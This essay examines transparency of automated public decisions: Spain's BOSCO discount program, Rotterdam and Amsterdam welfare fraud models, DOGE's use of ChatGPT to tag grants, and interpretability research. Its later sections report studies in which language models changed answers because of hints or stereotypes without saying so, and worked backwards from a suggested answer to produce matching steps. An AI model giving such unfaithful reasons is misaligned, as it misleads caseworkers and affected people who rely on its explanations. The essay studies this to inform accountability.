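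That argument supports some explanation, but not necessarily the release of code, since the ministry had already supplied a functional description. The court's reasoning about verification supports releasing the code itself. An administrative decision needs reasons, and in an automated decision those reasons lie in the parameters that programmers wrote into the code. The court held that without the code, nobody can check exactly whether the program's instructions match the decree. This check was more pressing because BOSCO gave refused applicants no reasons, a single mistake in it would recur in every similar case, and Spain had no independent authority that supervised such programs. Civio's claim to see the code would have been weaker if a competent inspector had tested BOSCO regularly.

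The court agreed with the government that copyright covered BOSCO, a point Civio had already conceded. But it reasoned that copyright exists mainly to reward authors and let them recover their investment, and that this purpose matters much less when a ministry writes a program because the law requires one and has no plans to sell it. The court added that a requester could sign a confidentiality undertaking if the ministry feared misuse, though the order does not require one. The court's reasoning would help requesters less if the state had bought the program from a company, as Wisconsin's courts did with COMPAS scores.

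The court could not reopen the lower courts' finding that disclosure carries some security risk, but it could ask whether that risk justified secrecy. It found that the lower courts had never weighed the risk against the public's interest in disclosure. The Cryptologic Centre's warning applied to any program, so accepting it would have kept all government code secret. The court also pointed out that BOSCO's code contains no applicant's data, that Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app, and that outside scrutiny can reveal weaknesses early. Without finding that release was safe, it held that the government had described the danger too vaguely to outweigh the public's interest in checking a program that decides on help for poor households.

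The ruling's scope is debatable. Civio reads it as applying to any program that public bodies use and that affects citizens. The court said only that such programs call for transparency, which may sometimes require access to the code. An authority that gave full reasons for its decisions and submitted its program to independent tests could argue that its case was different.

### Ordered but not delivered

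The ministry has not handed over the code. Civio was still waiting at the end of 2025 and made enforcing the judgment one of its goals for 2026. In early December 2026, more than a year after the ruling, Civio wrote in *Te van a deber muchas explicaciones*, an appeal for new members, that the code had still not been delivered as ordered and that the people responsible had faced no consequences for the delay.

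Bovens's definition of accountability requires that the actor may face consequences. Here a forum questioned the ministry and ruled against it, but so far the ministry has been able to carry on as before. The case does not seem unusual. Civio counted 324 transparency rulings that Spain's central government had failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025, and 942 at regional and local level. The judgment may still help elsewhere. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) describes Civio's plan to cite it in new requests for algorithms, including some that the social security and public employment services use. Meanwhile, Civio cannot tell whether BOSCO contains mistakes beyond those it found in 2019.

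### What the code would add

With the code, a programmer and a lawyer could match each condition in the decree to the lines that apply it. They could see whether the limits are right, whether the program checks every route to the discount before it refuses someone, and whether it requires anything that the law does not. Better still, they could run the program on a few thousand invented households, including some that sit exactly on a limit or qualify by two routes, with made-up records in place of the real databases.

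Some of this would be possible without the code. If the ministry let outsiders submit invented households to the running program, they could compare its results with the decree and find many of the same errors. An auditor would want both the tests and the code. A reader of the code might spot a mistake that affects only a rare combination of circumstances, which tests can miss. But the tests examine the program in use, whereas a copy of the code might be out of date.

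BOSCO is well suited to this kind of check because the decree sets out the right answer. People examining a disclosed trained model, such as Rotterdam's, have a harder task because the law doesn't define the right fraud score for a claimant.

The widowed pensioner would learn much less from the code. Her electricity company has told her that she does not meet the requirements, and she wants to know which one she failed and why. The code contains the conditions for all applicants, but not the income in her tax records or the household size the company entered. She would need those figures, and probably a programmer's help, to work out why she was refused. The Tribunal Supremo notes that the duty to explain automated decisions under European data protection law is not the same as a duty to hand over code. The EU's highest court held earlier in 2025 that a formula alone is not an explanation.

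A useful reason would fit on one line: "You applied on grounds of income, and your household's income of 14,000 euros is above your limit of 12,600." (The figures are invented.) A rule-based program has to make this comparison anyway, so it could print the result with almost no extra work, and the statement would accurately reflect how the program decided. The pensioner could then correct a wrong figure or ask about the other routes. One obstacle is privacy, because the answer goes to the electricity company, which should not be told her income. The court accepted this as a sensible reason to keep the details from the company, but observed that the ministry offered applicants no other way to learn them. The ministry could send the details directly to applicants.

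She would also need somewhere to take her objection. The decree sends her to the consumer complaints service, as if her dispute were with the company, but the company only passes on the ministry's result.

### Publishing code as a regulation

Civio also made a more ambitious argument, which the court rejected. Spanish copyright law does not protect regulations, official decisions or official translations of them. Civio argued that BOSCO translates the decree into a programming language and works as the real regulation for each applicant, because the company must follow BOSCO's result even if it conflicts with the decree. If so, the code should be public as a matter of course. Javier de la Cueva, Civio's lawyer, stated the general principle in 2019: "Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed".

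The court answered that BOSCO is a tool for checking conditions that other texts set. This seems legally right, since the decree prevails wherever it and the code differ. Calling the code a regulation might even give a programmer's mistake more legal authority than it deserves. But the court also describes the code as a translation of the rules into computer language and says it contains the reasons for each decision, which concedes much of what Civio meant.

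A government publishes a regulation for everybody before it takes effect, without being asked. Under the judgment, somebody has to request the code, overcome the objections to releasing it and then wait for the ministry to comply. They may also have to keep the code confidential. Publication by default would have spared Civio six years in court. It would hardly have helped anyone cheat, because BOSCO's conditions are already public, and a household that learns them and applies is doing what the scheme intends. No ministry wants to put frequent corrections through the procedure for a new decree, but it could post each version of the code online when it goes into use.

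The usual reply is that publishing code achieves little without readers who can understand it, whom Kemper and Kolkman call a critical audience. The form of a release can make their work harder. In 2016 the French education ministry released code from Admission Post-Bac, the system that allocated university places to school-leavers, as scanned pages. Someone had to turn the images back into text before anyone could search or run the program. The French government has published other programs online with installation instructions, so it could have released this code in a more usable form. AlgorithmWatch reports that a man in Germany who asked for the code of an education ministry's auditing tool had to read it on a screen at the ministry.

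Even code that is complete, well known and easy to obtain can go unread. OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. A version from March 2012 let one computer check that its connection to another was alive by sending a short message, stating its length and getting the same message back. The code never checked the stated length against the real one. An attacker could send a single character, claim that it was 64,000 characters long, and receive whatever lay next to it in the other machine's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. Kroll and colleagues cite this flaw, known as Heartbleed, against relying on open code. A large part of the internet relied on OpenSSL, but hardly anyone had the job of looking for its mistakes, and the flaw remained for over two years. In 2014 a Google engineer found it while reviewing the code line by line, and a Finnish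 security company found it independently while working on its testing tools.

Heartbleed is evidence against assuming that somebody will notice errors in public code, and so against relying too much on the Supreme Court's hope that scrutiny will strengthen BOSCO. It is a poor argument for secrecy, since one of its discoverers needed the code to find it. Few people read regulations either, but that is no reason to keep them secret. Civio reads Spain's official gazette every morning on behalf of people who never open it. One reader was also enough to expose two mistakes in BOSCO. Civio knew the discount scheme and wanted to find errors, and it found them from the documents alone after callers had given it a reason to look.

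## Welfare fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam and Amsterdam each trained a model to help choose whose welfare claims to investigate. Unlike with BOSCO, outsiders had no decree to check the models against, so they could only find out how the models treated people and argue about whether that was acceptable. Rotterdam's model was too complicated for anyone to read, but Amsterdam built one that people could read, partly because its officials wanted to avoid a repeat of the national childcare benefits scandal.

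### How Rotterdam scored people on welfare

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a model that the consultancy Accenture had helped to build. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 people with the highest scores. Some only had to send in documents. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, reports that investigators visited others at home, sifting through their laundry and counting toothbrushes. People could lose some or all of their benefits because of small errors.

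The developers of Rotterdam's fraud model trained it to predict whether an investigation would lead the city to reclaim money or to stop or adjust a benefit. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the city's draft report on the project, explains that they used these outcomes because the records often did not show whether someone had cheated on purpose. As a result, the training data did not distinguish people who had misread a form from people who had committed fraud.

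The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, command of Dutch and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. It passed them through 500 decision trees. A decision tree sorts people by a series of questions, such as "Is this person a woman?", and assigns a number to each resulting group. Rotterdam's trees used up to nine questions each. The training method, gradient boosting, builds the trees one after another so that each corrects some of the earlier trees' errors. The model added up a person's 500 numbers and converted the total into a score between 0 and 1.

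In Rotterdam's model, the effect of being a woman depends on the other inputs, because a single decision tree may split on gender, then on children, then on language. The invented fraud score, by contrast, adds a fixed number of points for each input.

The model did somewhat better than chance. In a 2017 trial, the city investigated 151 people with high scores and stopped the benefit or reclaimed money in about 40% of cases, compared with 30% in a control group. It stopped 22% of the benefits in the high-scoring group and 9% in the control group. The project team thought wider use could save about 2 million euros a year. But about 60% of the high scorers went through an investigation after which the city neither stopped their benefit nor reclaimed money. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance data for Braun and colleagues, called the model "essentially random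 guessing". This seems too harsh given the trial results, but the city retrained the model every year, so Mitchell may have judged a weaker version.

### What the journalists had to do

Braun and colleagues investigated the model for Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom working with the magazine WIRED. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam gave them this much access. The city first released the code that trained the model, a list of the inputs and some evaluations. The code included a script for checking whether the model flagged people of a certain age, gender, district or relationship status too often. The city confirmed that it had not used the script, though including it in the code could have suggested otherwise.

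After months of negotiation, Rotterdam also handed over the trained model. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts instead, but it accidentally included the underlying records, without names, in the web page that displayed the charts. The records did not show which people investigators had found to be at fault.

Twitter's release of its recommendation code shows how much outsiders miss without the trained model. In March 2023 the company published much of the code that picks posts for users' feeds, but not the trained ranking model or its training data. The code showed that the model estimated how likely a user was to like, reply to or report a post, and that the program combined these estimates using fixed multipliers, with a probable reply counting 27 times as much as a probable like. Without the model, readers could not compute the estimates, so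 they could not work out how the system would rank an actual post. In January 2026 the company, by then called X, published code for a newer system in which a large neural network replaces most of the hand-written rules, so the code explains even less of the ranking.

The journalists had Rotterdam's trained model, so they could score anyone. They first scored the real records and compared groups. This showed who got high scores but not why, since women might score higher than men only because the women in the data were younger. So they made two copies of the records, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and left the other inputs unchanged. Any difference between a person's two scores came from gender. They did the same for the other inputs and counted how many people scored above the high-risk threshold, which they set so that 10% of the original records exceeded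 it.

Changing only gender made women 1.25 times as likely as men to score above the cutoff. Changing several inputs together so that everyone had poor rather than good Dutch made people 2.2 times as likely to score above it. Age had the largest effect of any single input and could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.56, with the young scoring highest. The model learned this from training data that included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880.

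The two kinds of test sometimes gave different results. Parents' share of the high-risk group was about 1.7 times their share of the records. When the journalists made everyone a parent of one child and changed nothing else, the high-risk group grew by only 9%. Most of the overrepresentation came from other things that parents have in common, such as having been in a relationship.

The journalists also changed several inputs at once. The profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as that of a single Dutch man to be flagged. This method can produce profiles that match almost no real people, such as a 65-year-old with a toddler, so these figures are less certain than those from changing one input. The journalists repeated their tests on artificial records and mostly got similar results.

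These tests show that the model treated groups unequally, but not whether it was wrong about anyone. The journalists did not have the results of the investigations, so they could not compare the model's accuracy between groups. If people with poor Dutch make more mistakes on forms, a model trained to find overpayments will flag them more often, and sometimes correctly. Rotterdam did not use this argument to defend the language inputs. It accepted the overall findings, which matched its own tests, and concluded that command of Dutch was an unacceptable stand-in for a migrant background. It had changed its selection of inputs four times before it stopped using the model in 2021.

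### Why the model gave no recipient a reason

The journalists' findings are about averages, so they do not explain why the model flagged a particular recipient. To find out, she would have needed her own 315 values and someone to run them through the model repeatedly with small changes. The city had the data and the model to do this, but the result might have been a long list of changes that each moved her score slightly. The score she had to stay below to avoid investigation also depended on other people's scores, because the city investigated those ranked highest.

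According to the Pulitzer Center, a non-profit that supports journalism, auditors found in 2021 that welfare recipients in Rotterdam could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. Most therefore had no reason to ask for an explanation. The auditors also warned that some of the model's data could lead to biased results, and the city paused the model that year.

Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation, later asked a committee that included two ombudsman officials, an alderman from another city and two academics whether a city may select people in this way. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) answered in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* that it may, but only under strict conditions, including that it can explain the selection to the person. They thought Rotterdam's method failed this condition because the city could at best tell someone how many of the trees had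 selected her because of her age and how many because of her living situation. To object, she would have to dispute the workings of hundreds of trees, which they considered practically impossible.

Even that statement would not have been faithful to the model. Each tree in a boosted model contributes a number, not a vote on whether to select a person, and one tree's number may depend on age and living situation together. The committee did not consider feature attributions, which the city could have calculated for each person. An attribution would have given her something to check, though with 315 inputs it would still have needed drastic shortening.

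El Aazani and colleagues wanted letters to tell people, for example, that the city had selected them because they were in a certain age range and lived with a housemate. A recipient who lives alone can dispute that, and can also ask why living with a housemate should matter. The committee expected the city to be able to justify each input. It approved of using missed appointments and age, but not postcode, gender or number of children. It would have allowed more inputs if the investigations had been meant to help people correct mistakes rather than catch them out.

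### A model with fifteen readable parts

Amsterdam began work on Smart Check in 2019, for use on people applying for welfare rather than those already receiving it. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that caseworkers already sent suspicious applications to investigators, who found nothing wrong in more than half of them. The city hoped a model would lead to fewer investigations and find more of the applications with real problems. It expected to save 2.4 million euros a year and to spare up to 125 residents from debt collection. The article came out of a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

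Smart Check had 15 inputs, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It was an explainable boosting machine. Like Rotterdam's method, this one builds small trees one after another to correct earlier errors, but each tree may ask about only one input. The trees that ask about assets can therefore be added up into a single curve, which shows how many points each level of assets is worth. The model's formula is

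z = constant + f₁(assets) + f₂(addresses) + … + f₁₅(last input)

and it turns z into a risk with the same 1/(1 + e^−z) as the invented fraud score. That score was the special case in which every curve is a straight line. A curve can also stay flat up to three addresses, say, and then rise steeply. Some explainable boosting machines include a few terms for pairs of inputs as well, which people can read from a coloured grid.

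Suppose the constant is −0.6, and an applicant gets 0.5 points for her addresses, 0.3 for an earlier benefit, 0.2 for her assets and nothing for the rest. (These numbers are invented.) Then z is 0.4 and her risk is 0.60. Amsterdam's threshold was 0.56, so the model would flag her. If the city had counted one address twice, and the correct count was worth only 0.3 points, her corrected risk would be 0.55 and the model would not flag her. A caseworker could read this off the curves. The breakdown is faithful because the model calculates the score by adding exactly these numbers.

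It is less clear whether the applicant would have seen this breakdown. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the government's Algorithm Register, Smart Check makes clear which data led to a flag. One employee would check the flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide on the application. The procedure has no step in which the applicant receives the breakdown.

### The welfare recipients' objections

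The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the plan. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 welfare recipients and their representatives, advised the city to stop. City staff had explained the model's purpose, inputs and bias tests to the council's members in late 2021.

Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists three objections from the council. The council thought it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of risk. It considered the use of so much personal data disproportionate when so few applications were irregular. In its letter, it put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

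The developers responded to the first objection by removing age and reducing the number of inputs, but they could not answer the other two by improving the model. Knowing how many points an extra address adds does not settle whether the city should score applicants to find a few wrongful claims. The complaint about democratic control also had some basis, since the elected city council heard of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the city was informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

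Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group. He may have been right about the outcome, but the members understood the model well enough to identify an input that the developers then removed, so a poor explanation alone can't explain their opposition.

### Testing for bias

The city ran its first model on about a year of past applications and had experts reinvestigate those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. It then compared the model's mistakes across groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

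| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of those with nothing wrong that it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of those flagged that had nothing wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and harder on Dutch applicants on the fourth. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones in this data deserved investigation. When these rates differ, a model that wrongly flags anyone cannot treat the groups equally on both the second and third measures. If it wrongly flags the same share of each group, it flags a larger share of the blameless applicants in the group where they are less common. The 60% and 47% are uncertain because they depend on human judgements that the city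 admitted were partly subjective.

Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few authorities do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

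The developers then changed the training data to give more weight to past cases in which a Western applicant had deserved investigation, and less to those in which a non-Western applicant had. They did the reverse for applicants who had not deserved investigation. In new tests, the gap between the two groups on the chosen measure almost disappeared.

Lighthouse Reports found that the correction considerably widened the gap on the fourth measure. The model had already been more likely to flag full-time parents wrongly, and this difference grew too. The city had not noticed because it had not checked whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned about this kind of problem, pointing out that a model could treat migrants fairly as a group and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

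### The pilot and the decision to stop

In mid-2023 Amsterdam tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but it flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and it was no better at identifying those that warranted investigation. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the first model's errors.

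The extra flags came from a threshold that was too low for everyday use, because more than half the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the threshold. Lighthouse Reports found no similarly simple explanation for the reversed bias. Some of it may have been chance, since a pilot of this size would include few wrongly flagged people in each group.

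Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, in which the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The less favourable figures probably deserve more weight, because they come from detailed counts that the city supplied to the journalists. Neither comparison is very firm, though, because Lighthouse Reports understood that the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which would have left nothing to compare it with directly. The accounts differ less on bias. Openresearch.amsterdam calls the test inconclusive, and de Koning told the journalists that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination.

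De Koning wanted about another year to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found a biased algorithm very difficult to justify and that some parties would have been right to criticise him for it. This is close to accountability in Bovens's sense. Council members held a session on how Smart Check worked and in April 2024 agreed to end it. The city estimated that the project had cost roughly 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for Deloitte.

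The Algorithm Register marks Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still contains the outdated claim that the model assesses applications better than staff do and treats most groups more equally.

### What people could see and what they still disputed

Readability helped less in finding the bias than the model's name might suggest. Amsterdam found it by comparing outcomes between groups, which works with any model whose results are known. The journalists found large disparities in Rotterdam without reading the trees, which is consistent with Krishnan's argument about auditing. The curves also could not explain why the bias reversed in the pilot, because they show only how the score depends on each input. The pattern of mistakes also depends on who applies and how caseworkers judge the applicants.

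A readable model is more helpful when it has learned an absurd rule. An early version in Rotterdam learned that people who lived outside the city were much more likely to receive benefits unlawfully. The developers saw that this made little sense, since nobody known to live elsewhere could have got a Rotterdam benefit. Investigators had entered the true addresses after catching people, so the model was "predicting" the results of investigations from information found during them. The developers noted that other inputs could have the same fault and that it could be harder to spot there.

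A short list of inputs also gave the Participation Council something specific to argue about, but it did not bring the two sides together, because they already agreed on many of the facts. The developers knew the first model was biased. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, knew the caseworkers were biased too and said her group had always maintained this. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, thought that by stopping it, the city had merely chosen to return to the caseworkers' bias. The city has promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times.

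De Zwart thought a fairer version would not have solved the problem, because he doubted that it was acceptable for a city to judge applicants by patterns in other people's past behaviour at all. People who understand every curve in Smart Check can still disagree about that. He also asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply for it. Such a model would also make mistakes, but the people it wrongly flagged would get an unnecessary offer of help instead of an investigation.

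## Language models: published weights and self-written explanations

The models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam gave caseworkers a number. A language model, which learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, can give a caseworker an answer and reasons for it. The model generates these reasons in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that they describe how it reached the answer. Because the reasons read like an explanation, an agency might mistakenly think they solve the problem that Rotterdam had with its 500 trees.

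### Reasons in a spreadsheet

In early 2025 DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, set out to cancel grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US agency that funds scholars, writers and research institutions. The agency's staff had rated its grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion, or DEI. Justin Fox, a DOGE official, gave ChatGPT the short descriptions of grants that the staff had marked "N/A". He began his prompt with "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and requested an answer of under 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. Fox entered each answer as the grant's "DEI Rationale" in the spreadsheets that DOGE used to pick grants for cancellation.

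In the lawsuit that followed, Judge McMahon's (2026) *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* gives examples. One project examined how the plastics industry had pushed American cities to rewrite their building codes. ChatGPT answered yes, on the grounds that the industry had influenced municipal officials, and added the tag "#DEI". Another project would have digitised old books with movable flaps. The rationale was that it was "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts".

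Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, received the spreadsheets but did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. He wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant if its rationale showed no DEI component. Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh rejected this advice and in early April cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over 100 million dollars in total.

The grantees saw none of the rationales. One version of the form letter told them the agency was redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda". It did not mention ChatGPT, DEI or anything about the recipient's project. DOGE staff had typed McDonald's name at the bottom. In May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The public knows about the prompt and the rationales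 because the grantees sued and obtained emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

### What the weights would have added

OpenAI has not published the weights of the models behind ChatGPT, though other developers let anyone download theirs. Suppose a grantee could have downloaded the model that Fox used.

To answer Fox's prompt, the model splits the text into short pieces called tokens and turns each into a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through dozens of layers, each of which mixes information between tokens and multiplies the lists by large tables of weights. It then calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The grantee would find nothing in this calculation like the 0.4 points for each house move in the invented fraud score. The weights that produced "Yes." for the plastics project also produce recipes and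 Spanish translations. If the model has learned something like a rule about what counts as DEI, that rule is spread over a great many weights that also help with other tasks. Reading all the weights of a 70-billion-weight model at one per second would take about 2,200 years, and the reader would not find a rule written among them.

Published weights let people run the model themselves. With the exact weights, prompt and settings, the grantee could confirm that the model gives this answer, then change a few words and see whether the answer changes, as the journalists did in Rotterdam. The settings matter because models usually choose among the likely tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce "Yes." on one run and "No." on another. People can run similar tests through a company's website, but the company may replace or withdraw the model at any time.

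The prompt explains the humanities grant results better than the weights would. Fox asked whether each project related "at all" to DEI, without defining the term, and gave only a cursory description of it. A question that broad is likely to get a yes for almost any project about history or culture. McMahon also suggests that ChatGPT inferred what the officials wanted from their repeated requests and supplied it. That is possible, but the wording of the question may be enough to explain the results. Someone with access to the model could test this by asking about the same projects in more neutral terms.

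### Tracing a computation

Researchers can also use a model's weights to study how it arrives at an answer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published some of the best-known work of this kind in March 2025. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues set out the method in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

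The units inside a language model are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to reproduce much of the model's computation with "features", of which only a few are active at any time. People can often label a feature by reading the texts that activate it, which might all be about Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and draw the result as a graph.

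The second network only approximates the first, and Busuioc raises the same objection to explaining a large model with a simpler one. To address this, the researchers strengthen or suppress a feature in the original model and check whether the output changes as expected from the graph. When they asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas leading to the answer "Austin". When they replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

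They also asked the model to add 36 and 59. The graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got this answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, but it is not the computation the researchers found. The model seems to have learned to explain addition from explanations people wrote, and to have learned separately how to add.

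In another test, the researchers gave the model a calculation too hard for it to do internally and mentioned that they had got 4. The model wrote out steps that ended in 4. According to the graph, it had worked backwards from the suggested answer to find an intermediate figure that fit. If a caseworker tells a model which decision she expects, it could likewise produce reasons by working backwards from that decision.

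The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are among these successes. Even a good graph captured only part of what the model did. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of expert work, and an immigration file can run to many pages. The method also did not explain how the model selects which earlier words to draw on, which could be the most important question about a long file.

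Outsiders need the weights to do this work, which is a better reason to publish them than the hope that people will read the weights themselves. In 2025 Anthropic released tools for tracing small open models, and that December Google DeepMind published features for its Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights. But an agency could not put such a graph in a decision letter. Specialists would have to turn it into something the affected person could use, and even a complete graph would not show whether the agency had a good reason to refuse her.

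### Whether a model's stated reasons are faithful

Asking the model why it gave an answer takes much less work. Fox's prompt could hardly have produced a faithful explanation, though, because ChatGPT had to write "Yes." or "No." before giving its rationale. Each token a language model writes can depend only on the text before it. Unless the version Fox used did some hidden reasoning first, the text of the rationale cannot have influenced the verdict.

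When a model reasons before it answers, its reasons can at least affect the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested whether such reasoning was faithful, meaning that it reflected how the model reached its answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts that contained a hint, either worked examples in which the correct option was always (A) or a suggested answer. The models often switched to the option that the hint favoured, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported such answers, and only one mentioned the hint.

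The same study included a test closer to a caseworker's job. The researchers described two people, of different races for instance, along with some weak evidence about one of them, and asked the models which person had done something. Then they repeated the question with the evidence about the other person. The models tended to rely on the evidence when it pointed to the person a stereotype would suggest, and to dismiss it when it pointed to the other. None of the explanations mentioned the stereotype, and each could look sensible by itself, so the inconsistency showed only when the researchers compared the two versions.

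Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) measured how often two of these models acknowledged a hint. The researchers asked each question with and without one of six kinds of hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion or an answer that the user had supposedly obtained without permission. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so an agency should not assume that a long explanation is complete.

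These rates probably exaggerate the problem for some kinds of reasoning. In August 2025 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that when a clue was so complicated that a model had to work through it in writing, the written reasoning almost always showed that it had done so. But many of the influences that worry people in public administration are simple, such as an applicant's nationality or a caseworker's remark that the claim looks doubtful, and these can sway a model without it writing out any steps.

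All of these figures describe particular models from 2023 to 2025, so they are not estimates for a newer model or a different task. However, agencies do not always use new models. In April 2026, Britain's Home Office began using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for summaries throughout its asylum casework. An agency would have to test its own model with its own prompt. It could take a few hundred old files, change only the nationality or the caseworker's remark, run both versions, and count how often the outcome changed with no mention of the altered detail in the reasons. This test requires neither the weights nor a graph, but it can reveal only the influences that someone thought to test.

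### Reasons that somebody can check

A reason may still be a good argument even if it does not accurately describe what happened inside a model. A lawyer who receives the reason "the applicant's income is above the limit" can check it against the payslips and the law, and the result does not depend on who or what wrote it. Similarly, McDonald could see that some of the DEI rationales did not support their conclusions, although he knew nothing about ChatGPT's role.

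A specific reason can be useful even when it is wrong, as a Canadian case shows. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026) retells the Toronto Star's report about Kémy Adé, a health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. In February 2026 the immigration department refused her permanent residence, saying her duties did not match the work experience she claimed. The duties it listed included wiring control circuits and building robot panels, which she had never done or claimed to have done. Her lawyer asked the department to reconsider, and it reopened the file.

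In a disclaimer in the refusal letter, the department said that it had used generative AI in reviewing the application and that an officer had verified all generated content. Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a repost of part of the Star's article, adds that the department denied using the AI to make or recommend the decision. The lawyer believed the AI had made up the job description, and said he would love to see what the officer saw. It is also conceivable that an officer mixed up two files. The lawyer could prove the mistake without knowing its cause, but the department needs to know the cause to protect the next applicant.

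Adé would have had much less to go on if the department had written only that she did not meet the requirements. Cassandra Fultz, a practitioner quoted in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, regularly sees refusals that state only that the purpose of a trip is inconsistent with a temporary stay, without discussing the evidence. The department, IRCC, explains in *Explaining application refusals* (2025) that it now encloses the deciding officer's notes with most refusals. It began doing this for temporary residence in July 2025 and for permanent residence in May 2026, three months after Adé's refusal. It may remove sensitive parts of the notes, and it tells applicants who go to court to request the full reasons there.

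An official's check is useful only if the official looks at the file itself. IRCC's position on this is unclear. Its *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister from the month of Adé's refusal, states that the department does not allow tools like ChatGPT "in support of decision-making on client applications", but also lists creating summaries among the department's uses of generative AI. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* may reconcile the two statements, since it classes summaries as administrative work outside the decision-making process. But if an officer relies on a summary that gives an applicant the wrong job, the summary has affected the decision, however the department classes it.

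Britain uses summaries in a similar way. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a critical report published in October 2026 by Open Rights Group, which campaigns against these tools, explains that the Home Office uses GPT-4o to summarise asylum interviews without telling claimants. In a pilot, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete. After the national launch, Home Office experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July 2026. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that 45 of 203 checked summaries failed. The Home Office has not published its marking form, so it is unclear how serious the failures were.

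Claimants may correct the record of their interview but are not shown the summary, which, according to Illingworth, is what the decision-maker actually reads. The Home Office disputes that the tools have such influence. It told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and use the tools only to find their way around interview records and policy information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Caseworkers who go back to the transcript can catch an omission, but those who check their reasons only against the summary will repeat its mistakes in a letter that looks properly argued.

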